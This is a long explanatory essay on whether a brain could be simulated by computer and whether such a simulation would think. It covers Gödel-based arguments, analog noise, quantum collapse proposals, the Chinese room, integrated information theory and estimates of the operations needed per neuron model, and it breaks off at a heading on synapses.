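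1. If I believed G, I would also believe that I believed it.
2. But G states that I do not believe G, so I would believe a contradiction.
3. I never believe contradictions, so I do not believe G.
4. That is what G states, so G is true.

The reasoner now believes G, having just concluded that it does not. None of these steps depends on the reasoner being a computer. Chalmers therefore rejects the assumption that we can know beyond doubt that we are sound, rather than the assumption that we are computers, and he allows that we may be sound.

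Penrose answered that the contradiction disappears if we consider only beliefs of the form "this Turing machine never halts". His example is a believer that accepts such statements exactly when they are true. It can consistently trust itself because G is not a statement of that form. This is a good reply to the claim that self-trust is always contradictory. But, as Penrose acknowledges, no Turing machine can do what this believer does, and the example does not show that mathematicians are like it. Penrose's contradiction would not arise for a computable mathematician who was right about every such statement they accepted but could not be certain of that.

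Penrose's argument also fits brain simulation poorly, because it concerns an idealised mathematician who makes no mistakes, while a simulation has to reproduce a real brain. Penrose conceded that the first two printings of *Shadows of the Mind* contained an error about Gödel's theorem. A program that reproduced such errors might well be inconsistent, and Gödel's theorem does not limit inconsistent systems. Chalmers prefers not to rest the case on this point, because it would suggest that people can see the truth of Gödel sentences only because their reasoning is unsound, and the objection about self-knowledge does not depend on human inconsistency.

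### Exact real numbers

A neuron's voltage and the strength of a synapse vary smoothly, so physicists usually describe them with real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (1994), Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a certain type of neural network can compute exactly what a Turing machine can if its connection strengths are fractions. They also proved that if the strengths can be any real numbers, a network of fixed size can compute functions that no Turing machine can. With enough time, such a network can answer any yes-or-no question about strings of symbols, including whether a given Turing machine halts.

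The extra power comes from the digits of a connection's strength. Number all the Turing machines, and write the values of the halting function one after another as a binary fraction, say 0.1011… Suppose one connection has exactly this strength. Doubling it gives 1.011…, and the whole-number part, 1, is the answer for the first machine. Removing the 1 and doubling again gives 0.11…, so the answer for the second machine is 0. Repeating this gives the answer for any machine on the list.

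Noise quickly ruins this scheme. Suppose a neuron stores the number as a voltage between 0 and 100 mV, with random fluctuations of 0.1 mV. Each doubling also doubles the error, so after ten doublings the error is 102 mV, more than the entire range. The neuron can therefore supply about ten answers, which an ordinary computer could store in a short table.

Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen (1998) proved a general result of this kind in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*. They considered devices whose quantities stay within fixed limits and which must give the right answer with a probability safely above one half. Any noise that blurs neighbouring values together, however small, limits such a device to what can be done by a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. This is because noise makes nearby states behave almost identically,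 and a limited range has room for only a limited number of distinguishable states. A noisy brain with no external memory, such as a notebook, would then be less powerful than a Turing machine, though it could still have an enormous number of states.

Copeland has two replies to the argument from noise. The first is that Siegelmann and Sontag's networks also work with limited precision. This is true, but the precision they need increases with the length of the computation, and the noise in a neuron doesn't decrease as the computation gets longer. The second is that finite precision need not mean a fixed limit on precision. There might be a different simulating program for every level of noise, and no step-by-step method for finding the next program as the noise falls. This is logically possible, but a living brain is always noisy, so it never goes through an endless series of ever quieter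 states. A simulation only has to cope with the noise levels that brains actually have.

The logician Martin Davis objected that such a network produces uncomputable answers only because somebody has put an uncomputable number into it. For a brain to do the same, evolution or learning would have had to set a synapse correctly to infinitely many digits, with no evident way of checking them.

### Quantum effects and new physics

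In quantum mechanics a system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once. To describe it exactly, a computer needs a number for every combination of its parts' states. Fifty parts with two states each have 2^50 combinations, or about 10^15. Three hundred have about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Simulating a brain with quantum effects could therefore take far more memory and time than any ordinary computer has. The brain would still be computable, because a Turing machine has unlimited tape and time, and it can calculate every function on whole numbers that Deutsch's universal quantum computer can. Measurement outcomes are random, but quantum mechanics gives computable probabilities for them, which are all a simulation needs.

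Penrose therefore needs physics that goes beyond quantum mechanics. He proposes that a superposition of two arrangements of matter is unstable, because each arrangement would curve space and time differently. The superposition would collapse by itself into one of them after roughly ħ/*E*, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and *E* is a gravitational energy that measures how different the two arrangements are. For a collapse after 25 ms, *E* is about 4 × 10^−33 joules, roughly a trillion times smaller than the typical thermal energy of a single molecule at body temperature.

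Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that these collapses happen in microtubules, the protein tubes that help give cells their shape. Many of the proteins, across thousands of neurons or more, would enter a superposition together, and its collapse would adjust the strengths of many synapses at once. In 1996 Penrose wrote that the uncomputable element would lie in which state results from the collapse, not necessarily in its timing. He acknowledged that nobody has yet found the theory that would govern this outcome, and called his reasons for expecting it to be uncomputable "admittedly far from conclusive". Closely related collapse theories treat the outcome as pure chance, and if they are right, a simulation would need only random numbers to reproduce it.

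The proposal also requires superpositions to survive in warm tissue until they collapse as Penrose proposes. Normally, collisions and electric forces from the surroundings destroy them much earlier, a process called decoherence. In *Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (2000), the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10^−13 seconds, and a superposition of a neuron firing and not firing about 10^−20 seconds. Both times are far shorter than the thousandth of a second or longer that neurons take to do anything.

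Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules* (2002) that Tegmark had analysed a different model, in which the superposed states were much too far apart. Their corrected figure was 10^−5 to 10^−4 seconds, which is at least a hundred million times Tegmark's but still falls short of 25 ms by a factor of 250 or more. To close the gap, they suggested that ordered water, surrounding ions or energy from the cell's metabolism might shield the microtubules. The dispute depends largely on whether this shielding exists, which only experiments can decide.

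Some experiments have encouraged the proposal's supporters. In 2024 Sana Khan, Michael Wiest and colleagues reported that rats given a drug that binds to microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. The same year, Nathan Babcock and colleagues found that networks of light-absorbing molecules in microtubules emit ultraviolet light collectively at room temperature, which is a quantum effect. Wiest argued in a 2025 review that the evidence as a whole now favours a quantum theory of consciousness based on microtubules. But a drug that acts on microtubules could delay anaesthesia for ordinary chemical reasons, and collective light emission does not show that microtubules can sustain a superposition that lasts for milliseconds and alters synapses.

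Physicists have also tested the collapse itself. Under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, Sandro Donadi and colleagues looked for the faint radiation that one simple version of gravitational collapse predicts. In 2020 they reported too little radiation for that version to be correct. The result does not rule out Penrose's own proposal, because it does not specify how the collapse unfolds, which also makes it harder to test.

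None of these experiments bears on computability. Finding a long-lived superposition in a living neuron would show that brains use quantum mechanics, which a computer can simulate given enough time and memory. Penrose also hoped to explain conscious experience, but Chalmers finds it no easier to see why quantum processes in microtubules should produce it than why computation should.

### Copeland's open possibility

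Copeland regards it as an open empirical question whether a Turing machine can simulate the brain, and describes two ways the answer could be no. The brain might be a non-classical computer, one that follows definite rules but has at least one basic operation that no Turing machine can imitate. Or it might not be a computer at all, yet behave in a way that only a non-classical computer could simulate.

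In 1939 Turing described oracle machines, which are ordinary Turing machines with an extra component that supplies values of an uncomputable function, such as the halting function, on request. Copeland stresses that this component need not be intelligent and could be a brute physical mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another machine that could compute the halting function, the accelerating Turing machine. It performs each operation in half the time of the one before, so if the first takes one second, infinitely many take no more than two. The machine writes 0 on its tape and then simulates another Turing machine, changing the 0 to a 1 if that machine ever halts. After two seconds, the tape shows the correct value.

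This shows that a machine that can do more than a Turing machine is a coherent idea, but it doesn't make it likely that the brain is one. If the first operation took one millisecond, the fiftieth would have to take about 2 × 10^−18 seconds, and neurons do not speed up like that. According to the encyclopedia's entry, it is unknown whether the laws of our universe permit any machine of this sort.

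Penrose would not accept an oracle in the brain as the explanation either. He points out that Gödel's method also works on oracle machines, including those with stronger oracles, so by his reasoning the missing physics must go beyond all of these. This makes his conclusion harder to believe, because an argument that excludes so many mechanisms probably doesn't reveal a weakness specific to computers. That fits Chalmers's view that the trouble comes from assuming perfect self-knowledge.

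### What would count as evidence

Suppose someone appeared to have an oracle and correctly judged whether each of 1,000 Turing machines would halt. The chance of doing this by coin-tossing is 1 in 2^1000, but a Turing machine with the 1,000 answers stored in a table would do just as well. The same is true of any finite set of observations, since a finite list of results is always computable.

Checking the answers would also be difficult. An experimenter can confirm that a machine halts by running it until it does, but running it cannot by itself confirm that it never halts. That requires a proof, and where proofs exist, an ordinary program may be able to find the answers too. For example, researchers proved in 2024 that any Turing machine with five states and two symbols, started on a blank tape, either stops within 47,176,870 steps or never stops. A program can therefore settle every such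 machine by running it for that many steps, so a test that used only these machines could not reveal an uncomputable ability.

Maudlin used the point about tables against Penrose's suggestion that questions that probed deeply enough would eventually expose any computer. A person can understand only questions of limited length, and only a finite number of them in a lifetime, so a computer could in principle store a suitable reply to every possible conversation. Penrose objected that the table would be absurdly large. With 30 symbols there are about 5 × 10^147 messages of 100 characters. He added that whoever filled in the table would need the understanding in dispute. Copeland similarly says that the only way to work out a table's entries might be to run the device it describes.

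Penrose and Copeland are right that a table explains nothing. A table of past eclipses does not refute astronomy, and scientists would reasonably prefer a short uncomputable law to an enormous table that only repeated the data. But Maudlin's point about the data still holds, because only a function with infinitely many inputs can be uncomputable, and an experiment can test only finitely many of them.

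So the evidence would have to come indirectly, from testing a theory. Penrose compares the question with determinism. No experiment shows directly that the world is deterministic, but physicists can test a theory in other ways and then prove mathematically that the theory is deterministic. Similarly, physicists might find a theory that predicts new measurements better than its computable rivals, and prove that some of its consequences are uncomputable. Neuroscientists would then have to show that those consequences affect spikes or synapses in a warm, noisy brain by more than they already vary from trial to trial.

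## Would a simulated brain be thinking?

Suppose brains are computable, and a simulation of someone's brain talks, learns and solves problems just as that person would. The simulation might still not be thinking, if reproducing the process of thinking is different from thinking. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argues that it is different. He accepts that brains are machines, that some machines can therefore think, and that a computer can simulate a brain. But he argues that running a program is never enough for thinking.

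### The Chinese room

Searle's first target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, the program should answer no, even though the story doesn't include this.

Searle imagines running the program by hand. He sits in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing, which the people outside call a script, a story and some questions. He knows no Chinese, but he has rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes. By following the rules, he unknowingly answers the questions as well as a native speaker would. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand the story either.

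Searle's argument is about intentionality, the way a mental state is about something, as a belief that it is raining is about the weather. He doesn't deny that the room can answer questions. He says much the same of his adding machine, which can calculate but doesn't know that "4" means 4. So the room is a counterexample to thinking in the functional sense only if reasoning requires a grasp of meaning beyond whatever produces the right answers by the right steps, as Searle believes it does.

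Many critics reply that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be part of him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Another reply supposes that the program reproduces the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responds by imagining that the man operates a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The man looks up which valves to turn, and after all the right "firings" a Chinese answer comes out at the far end. Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, so the program must have copied the order of the firings but not the causal powers that let a brain understand.

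The example depends on the intuition that plumbing couldn't understand anything, which is weak evidence about a system of this size. If the man updated one neuron per second, and each of 86 billion neurons needed an update for every simulated millisecond, one second of brain activity would take him about 2.7 million years. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, adds that it seems just as odd for a mass of neurons to produce a mind, yet it does. Searle says it is an empirical question which materials have the right causal powers, and allows that Martians might think with different chemistry. If so, imagining the pipes isn't enough to show that they lack those powers.

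### Universal machine or program?

The man in the room acts as a universal Turing machine, since he carries out whatever rules he receives. Yee argues that the man's ignorance of Chinese therefore proves little. The program describes another machine, which takes in and gives out Chinese. When the universal machine runs the program, both computations take place in the same hardware, and Yee considers them equally real.

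The machine that the program describes is therefore a better candidate for the thinker than the program or the universal machine. The program is only a description, and might never be run. The universal machine stays the same whether it is simulating a brain or calculating a payroll. Yee suggests that to find out what it is like to add, one should ask the calculator rather than the computer imitating it.

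This removes Searle's reason for denying that anything in the room understands Chinese, but it doesn't prove that anything does. Yee says that to conclude that something does, one would have to trust Turing's conversation test or know that the described machine does what Chinese speakers' brains do. A faithful brain simulation meets the second condition by assumption.

The same distinction answers the version in which the man memorises everything. Chalmers points out in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012) that nobody would expect the man to share the experiences of an ant that had crawled into his skull. Similarly, a memorised program could give rise to a second mind in his head without his knowing about it.

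Yee's paper also raises a possible problem for brain simulation. A universal machine looks up the result of each step in the table of the machine it simulates, so it need not repeat whatever happened inside the original during that step. Yee thinks an association with meaning could occur inside the original and be lost in the copy. How much a brain simulation loses this way depends on its level of detail. A point-neuron model reduces everything inside the cell to a few lines of arithmetic. If thinking depends only on the signals between neurons, the model loses nothing that matters, but if it depends on chemistry within the cell, the simulation needs finer detail.

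### Storms and sums

Searle argues that we have no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand than to expect a simulated rainstorm to make anyone wet. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad likewise argues in *The causal topography of cognition* (2012) that a computer can simulate the causes and effects that make up cognition but cannot produce cognition by doing so, just as a simulated furnace produces no heat.

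Calculation is different, because a computer that simulates a pocket calculator really does find the sum. Searle himself gave another example in 1990, when he remarked that he was writing on a machine that simulated an old-fashioned typewriter. The machine had no ribbon or metal type, but the article he wrote on it was real.

Chalmers calls a property an organisational invariant if a system keeps it through every change that preserves the pattern of cause and effect among its parts. Digestion is not an organisational invariant, because a stomach gradually replaced with pieces of metal that affected one another in the same pattern would stop breaking down food. Flying is not one either, because an aeroplane on the ground can have the same internal organisation as one in the air. Adding is one, because a machine with the same organisation can add whether its parts are cogs or transistors.

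Reasoning, planning and learning also seem to depend on a pattern of causes rather than on a particular material. We say that an animal has learned something when its past experience changes its later behaviour in a suitable way, whatever the animal is made of. Chalmers makes an exception for states that depend on the surroundings, such as knowing that it is raining. Neither a simulated brain nor a living one can know this if there is no rain.

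This is a strong answer to Searle about thinking in the functional sense, provided the simulation reproduces the brain's internal steps and not just its conversation. Conscious experience is harder to account for, because we don't define a toothache only by what causes it and what it makes people do. Chalmers therefore offers a separate argument for experience, which is much easier to reject.

### Does a wall run WordStar?

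All this assumes there is a fact about which computation a physical object carries out. Searle denied this in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* A circuit contains voltages, not 0s and 1s. Engineers might let four volts stand for one digit and seven for the other, but the physics doesn't require this. Searle argued that, by the usual definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the program. If a wall can run any program, running the right one can hardly be what makes a brain think.

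*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) examines Hilary Putnam's detailed version of the argument. Putnam divides the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute stages. A rock's exact physical state never repeats, so the stages are all different. He labels the first, third, fifth and seventh A, and the others B. The rock has then gone through ABABABA, just like a machine that alternates between two states. Suitable labels would match the rock to any other machine without inputs.

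But the labels only record what happened. Chalmers requires that a state labelled A reliably cause the system to enter a state labelled B, no matter how the system reached the first state. This must hold for every rule of the computation, including rules that a particular run never uses. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a state with no label.

This requirement is too easy to meet. Chalmers shows that anything containing a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings still implements every machine that takes no inputs. The requirement is harder to meet for machines that take inputs, but still too easy. For example, if a device that prints 0 for every number it receives also has a dial and a record of its inputs, it counts as running a program that tests whether each number is prime and then prints 0 either way.

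So Chalmers also requires each component of a computation's state to correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions to affect one another as the computation's rules specify. A state usually has many components, such as the squares of a tape or the voltages of simulated neurons. For a computation with 1,000 components, each with ten possible values, the rules must hold for all 10^1000 combinations. Chalmers puts the chance that an arbitrary set of states would satisfy the rules at less than one in (10^1000)^(10^1000).

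One can still cheat by having every component store the complete history of all the others. With three components, the records triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times longer. No real wall does this, but Chalmers admits that his definition should exclude such a system and doesn't. He also worries that requiring separate regions may be too strict, because ordinary computers move data around in memory, and the voltage of one simulated neuron might be stored in different places at different times. He suggests taking account of the pointers, which record where each item is stored, but leaves the details open.

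Searle foresaw that a tighter definition of computation might rule out the wall. He replied that a physical pattern still becomes a computation only when somebody interprets it as one, just as a piece of wood becomes a chair only when people use it as one. But the wood has its shape whether or not anyone sits on it. Likewise, if thinking depends on a pattern of causes, that pattern has to exist, but nobody has to interpret it as a computation.

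A more troubling objection concerns rules that are never used. Suppose a machine is going through the steps that supposedly produce an experience, and someone blocks a connection that would have mattered only if the input had been different. Everything the machine actually does stays the same. Maudlin argued in 1989 that the experience could hardly change either, even though the machine no longer implements the same computation. Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, presses a similar objection against Chalmers. Unused rules do matter for functional thinking. A recording of a chess player's moves can't play chess, because it would make the same moves against any opponent. It is much harder to see why a headache should depend on what would have happened with a different input.

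### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers's argument about experience starts with an ordinary conscious person, watching a basketball game with a headache. Chalmers then imagines the following steps.

1. A surgeon replaces one neuron with a silicon chip that responds to every signal as the neuron would. Tiny converters turn the chemical and electrical signals into digital ones and back again.
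2. The surgeon replaces a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can now communicate directly, without converters between them.
3. This continues until only chips are left. Each chip does its neuron's job, so the person behaves normally throughout.
4. Suppose that the final, all-silicon system has no experiences. Then they must either have vanished suddenly at some point or faded gradually.
5. If they vanished suddenly, a single neuron out of 86 billion made the difference, and swapping it back and forth would turn a whole field of experience on and off.
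6. If they faded, someone halfway through sees only a dull pink, but sincerely reports bright red uniforms. This person reasons perfectly well and is wrong about nearly everything they feel.

Chalmers finds both outcomes so implausible that he concludes the experiences would remain. A second version is meant to show that they would also stay the same. If silicon made red things look blue, colours would look noticeably different at two stages that differed in no more than a tenth of the brain. The silicon version of that tenth could be installed beside the living one, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch would change what the person saw from red to blue and back, but the person would never notice.

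Searle objected that the patient might go blind and be horrified to hear their own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Harnad likewise thinks only the patient could detect the change, but could do nothing to show it. Chalmers replies to Searle that the remaining neurons fire exactly as they would have done anyway, so nothing in the brain could correspond to the horror. This reply is convincing if beliefs depend on how the brain works, as nearly everyone who accepts brain simulation assumes.

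A better way to resist the argument is to accept that the patient would be mistaken. Some blind people with brain damage insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired, whereas his patient's is not. But the patient's reports stay the same only because the thought experiment requires all behaviour to stay the same, so they are not evidence that the experiences also stay the same. If feeling depends on the brain's physical dynamics, as heating depends on a furnace's, it could disappear without the patient reporting the loss. Actually performing the operation would not settle the matter, since the patient would say that everything was fine either way.

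One can also doubt that a chip could do everything a neuron does. This would not refute Chalmers's principle, which says only that systems with the same detailed organisation have the same experiences. In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen notes that the principle could be true even if only systems made of neurons and similar cells had that organisation. To support the claim that a simulated brain could be conscious, the principle must therefore be combined with evidence that other materials can match the brain's organisation.

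In a brain made of chips, every neuron has its own chip, but in an ordinary computer a few processors take turns updating all the simulated neurons. Chalmers addresses this difference by imagining a small demon in place of each neuron. Pairs of demons merge their duties until one demon does everything and keeps the records on paper. He thinks the experiences would survive this too, because the same pattern of cause and effect remains among the records. According to one prominent theory of consciousness, the experiences would not survive.

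### Integrated information

Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a kind of causal unity. It assigns a physical system a quantity, Φ, that measures how far the whole affects its own states beyond what its parts do separately. In a simplified example, two units, each either 0 or 1, are wired so that each copies the other's last state. If they are now 1 and 0, they will next be 0 and 1, so the present state determines both next states, which is two bits of information. If the wires are cut and each unit receives random noise instead, the present state determines neither, so the connection between the units accounts for both bits. If each unit instead copies its own last state, separating the two loses no information, and Φ is zero. The full theory uses a more elaborate measure and considers causes as well as effects.

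Φ is also zero for any circuit in which signals travel only forwards. Yet such a circuit can produce the same outputs as one with loops. An engineer can replace a loop that runs for ten steps with ten copies of the circuit in a row, each feeding the next. As *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) points out, two systems can therefore behave identically even though, according to the theory, one has some consciousness and the other has none.

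Giulio Tononi, who proposed the theory, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch applied it to brain simulation in *Consciousness* (2014). They considered a program that reproduces even the biophysics of individual synapses, and compared it to a simulation of a giant star, which does not bend space around the computer. In their view, only the physical machine counts. Each of its electronic switches takes signals from a few others and passes them to a few more, so they expect the computer to divide into many tiny systems with very low Φ. They inferred this from the wiring and did not calculate Φ for a whole computer.

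The program makes no difference, because it doesn't rewire the machine. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains that the theory also gives a low Φ at the level of the simulated neurons, because they affect one another only through the processor. For the same reason, the theory implies that consciousness would disappear at some point as Chalmers's demons merged, even though the reports of it would continue.

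Under the theory, consciousness does not require living tissue. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) states that a silicon brain whose physical causal structure was very similar to ours would be conscious. The theory also allows that the simulation could think in the functional sense, since it could reproduce every relevant interaction in the brain, but denies that it would have experiences.

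That makes the denial hard to test. Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued in *The unfolding argument* (2019) that circuits with and without loops can give the same outputs, including the same reports of experience, so no experiment based on what subjects say or do could support the theory's distinction between them. Defenders reply that each of us knows from our own experience that we are conscious, and that a theory may start from the features of that experience. Even if one accepts this starting point, reaching a conclusion about computer hardware takes much more argument.

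### Does a mind have to be alive?

Searle compared understanding to lactation and photosynthesis, which nobody expects from a simulation. He didn't explain which features of living tissue produce understanding, but more recent authors try to.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) argues that experience probably depends on being alive. A program can move unchanged from one computer to another, but a brain's activity can't be separated so cleanly from its material, because a neuron's signalling alters its structure and is bound up with the chemistry that keeps the cell alive. Seth also connects experience with the brain's constant work of predicting and regulating the state of the body. A simulated metabolism burns no sugar and has no body that could die. Seth distinguishes intelligence from consciousness, and his doubts about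 AI concern only consciousness. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present path, but less so if machines become more like brains or living things.

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru argue in *On biological and artificial consciousness* (2025) that brains compute differently from digital computers. Neurons fire separate spikes, but in fluid tissue where voltages and chemical concentrations vary continuously. Events at the scale of molecules, cells and whole networks also affect one another, so no single level contains the program. Milinkovic and Aru therefore think digital systems are unlikely to reproduce conscious processing. But a detailed simulation could represent all these levels and approximate the continuous quantities as closely as anyone wanted. Their conclusion would apply to such a simulation only if physical continuity mattered to experience in itself, and not just through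 its effects on what the neurons do. It may, but the differences they describe between brains and computers don't show that it does.

Only one of these biological arguments is mainly about what a system can do. Chirimuuta, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), asks whether brain-like performance is feasible in a different material. Evolution was under no pressure to keep the brain's operations separate from its chemistry, and using the particular properties of cells saved energy and material. For example, a transmitter molecule works because its shape fits a receptor, and a computer needs many operations to imitate this. Chirimuuta concludes that human-like general intelligence will require dramatic breakthroughs in bioengineering or in new kinds of inorganic computing.

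This casts doubt on whether a simulated brain could think in the functional sense, but because of the computing resources required, not because it is impossible in principle. Chirimuuta also questions whether the brain carries out any formal computation, since neuroscientists' equations are models that leave things out. But simulating the brain requires only equations that are accurate enough. The brain doesn't have to be a computer, just as the atmosphere doesn't have to be one for a computer to forecast the weather.

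### Mathematics without a simulated brain

Computers now do some intellectual work of the highest order without simulating a brain. One of Anthropic's Claude models found the core algorithm in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) with no human input. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every combination takes up to 2^*n* attempts. For more than two decades, many computer scientists had assumed that every method takes time that grows like 2^(*cn*), for some fixed *c* above zero. This assumption, known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is false because the new algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. OpenAI's AI also refuted the hypothesis, and *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (October 2026),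 reports that a computer program has checked OpenAI's proof.

Claude is an artificial neural network, but its units are far simpler than neurons and nobody copied its connections from a brain. It learned from a vast amount of human writing, but it could not have looked up this answer because nobody had written it down. Finding the algorithm took reasoning and problem-solving, which is thinking in the functional sense. So at least one demanding kind of thinking needs neither living cells nor a simulated brain. This weakens any claim that programs can only imitate such work, since a proof's validity does not depend on who or what produced it.

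The proof does not refute Chirimuuta, who is concerned with matching the brain's adaptability, robustness and energy efficiency all at once. Searle could also accept the proof and say that the model understood it no better than his adding machine understands 4. The proof does not show whether the model experienced anything while finding it. It is also poor evidence that a brain simulation would work, because the model found the proof without reproducing the steps of any brain.

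## How many operations a brain simulation needs

The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends on how much arithmetic the program does for each neuron and synapse, and how often. The usual measure of computing speed is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of numbers stored in a form like scientific notation.

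Estimates normally assume that the simulation runs as fast as the brain. A slower computer can do the same work but takes proportionally longer. If one second of brain activity takes 10^17 operations to simulate, a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s needs 100 seconds to simulate it.

### From a threshold to ion channels

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron requires the least computation of any spiking model. Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, counted four arithmetic operations and one threshold comparison per 1 ms step, which matches the update rule given earlier.

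The integrate-and-fire neuron takes few operations to simulate because it leaves out much of what real neurons do. Izhikevich listed 20 features of how real neurons fire, such as firing in bursts, slowing down under a steady input, and spiking when an inhibitory input ends. The integrate-and-fire neuron can reproduce only a few of these because it has one variable and a fixed threshold. Izhikevich considered it "one of the worst models to use" except for proving theorems.

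It also doesn't explain the spike. The program just records one when the voltage reaches the threshold. In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that produce the spike from the movement of ions through the membrane, based on measurements of a squid's giant nerve fibre. Musacchio (2024), in *Hodgkin-Huxley model*, calls their model a cornerstone of computational neuroscience.

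Let *V* now be the actual voltage across the membrane, which is about −65 mV at rest. With commonly used values, the main equation is

*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − 120 *m*³*h* (*V* − 50) − 36 *n*⁴ (*V* + 77) − 0.3 (*V* + 54.4)

Here *I* is the incoming current and *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The three subtracted terms are the sodium current, the potassium current and a general leak current. Each is a conductance, which measures how easily the ions get through, multiplied by the difference between *V* and the voltage at which that current would stop. Sodium therefore pulls the voltage towards 50 mV, and potassium pulls it towards −77 mV.

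The letters *m*, *h* and *n* stand for the fractions of three kinds of gate that are open. A sodium channel behaves as if it had three *m* gates and one *h* gate, all of which must be open for ions to pass, so the fraction of open channels is *m* × *m* × *m* × *h*. A potassium channel behaves as if it had four *n* gates. All three fractions follow the same kind of equation, which for *m* is

d*m*/d*t* = α (1 − *m*) − β *m*

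where α is the rate at which closed gates open and β is the rate at which open gates close. Both rates depend on the voltage, through exponential functions that Hodgkin and Huxley fitted to their measurements.

At rest, about 5 per cent of the *m* gates and 60 per cent of the *h* gates are open, so only about one sodium channel in 11,000 lets ions through. Suppose the voltage now jumps to 0 mV.

1. The *m* gates open, with a time constant of about 0.2 ms. Sodium rushes in and pushes the voltage higher still.
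2. The *h* gates close, with a time constant of about 1 ms, and shut off the sodium.
3. The *n* gates open, with a time constant of about 1.6 ms. Potassium leaves the cell and brings the voltage back down.

The spike comes from these differences in speed. A program has to follow them closely, which is why Izhikevich used steps of 0.1 ms for this model instead of 1 ms. He counted 120 operations per step, assuming ten for each exponential. Counting directly from the equations gives nearly the same number:

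| Part of one 0.1 ms step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Six exponentials, at ten operations each | 60 |
| The remaining arithmetic for the six gate rates | 20 |
| Updating *m*, *h* and *n* | 18 |
| The three currents and the new voltage | 18 |
| Total | 116 |

Ten steps per millisecond take about 1,200 operations, 240 times as many as the integrate-and-fire neuron needs. Each step requires 24 times as much arithmetic, and there are ten times as many steps because each is shorter.

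The second factor is open to dispute, because it depends on how accurate the answer has to be. Izhikevich recommended his own two-variable model, which takes only 13 operations per millisecond and can reproduce all 20 features. Skocik and Long, in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, worked out how short the time steps must be for each model to give accurate results, and concluded that Izhikevich's model needs about as much computation as Hodgkin and Huxley's. In *On the accuracy and computational cost of spiking neuron implementation*, Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2020) found that the Hodgkin-Huxley model was the most accurate and needed little computation, while Izhikevich's needed the most. They regard operation counts as "theoretical but not practical indicators" of the computation required. So 1,200 operations per millisecond is a reasonable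 order of magnitude for the Hodgkin-Huxley model, but the 240-fold gap between the models could shrink considerably if both must be equally accurate.

### Adding the branches

Both models treat the neuron as a single point, but a real neuron receives most of its input on dendrites, thin branches that may carry thousands of synapses. A compartment model divides the branches into segments, each with its own voltage and often its own ion channels. Current flows between neighbouring segments in proportion to the difference between their voltages. If a branch is at −50 mV and the cell body at −65 mV, current flows towards the body and raises its voltage.

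In a neuron with branches, the location of an input matters. Several synapses active together on one branch can set off a local spike there, while the same number scattered over the whole cell might have little effect. This lets a single neuron respond to particular combinations of inputs, which a point neuron cannot do because it adds up all its inputs in one place.

The number of operations grows roughly in proportion to the number of segments. Five Hodgkin-Huxley segments in a row need about 600 operations per step, and passing current between them adds only about 16. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five segments are thought to be enough in many situations, although highly detailed models may need hundreds.

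Multiplying by 1,000 milliseconds and 86 billion neurons gives the cost of all the neurons in a human brain, without any synapses:

| Neuron model | Operations per ms | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire, 1 ms steps | 5 | 4 × 10^14 |
| Izhikevich's two-variable model | 13 | 1 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 1,200 | 1 × 10^17 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 5 compartments | 6,000 | 5 × 10^17 |
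| Hodgkin-Huxley, 1,000 compartments | 1,200,000 | 1 × 10^20 |

The choice of neuron model alone therefore changes the total by a factor of about 240,000. *Beyond LIF Neurons on Neuromorphic Hardware* (Ward and Rhodes, 2022) reports that designers of chips that imitate networks of spiking neurons have largely ignored the biologically realistic models because those models take too much computation.

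### Synapses: every step or every spike

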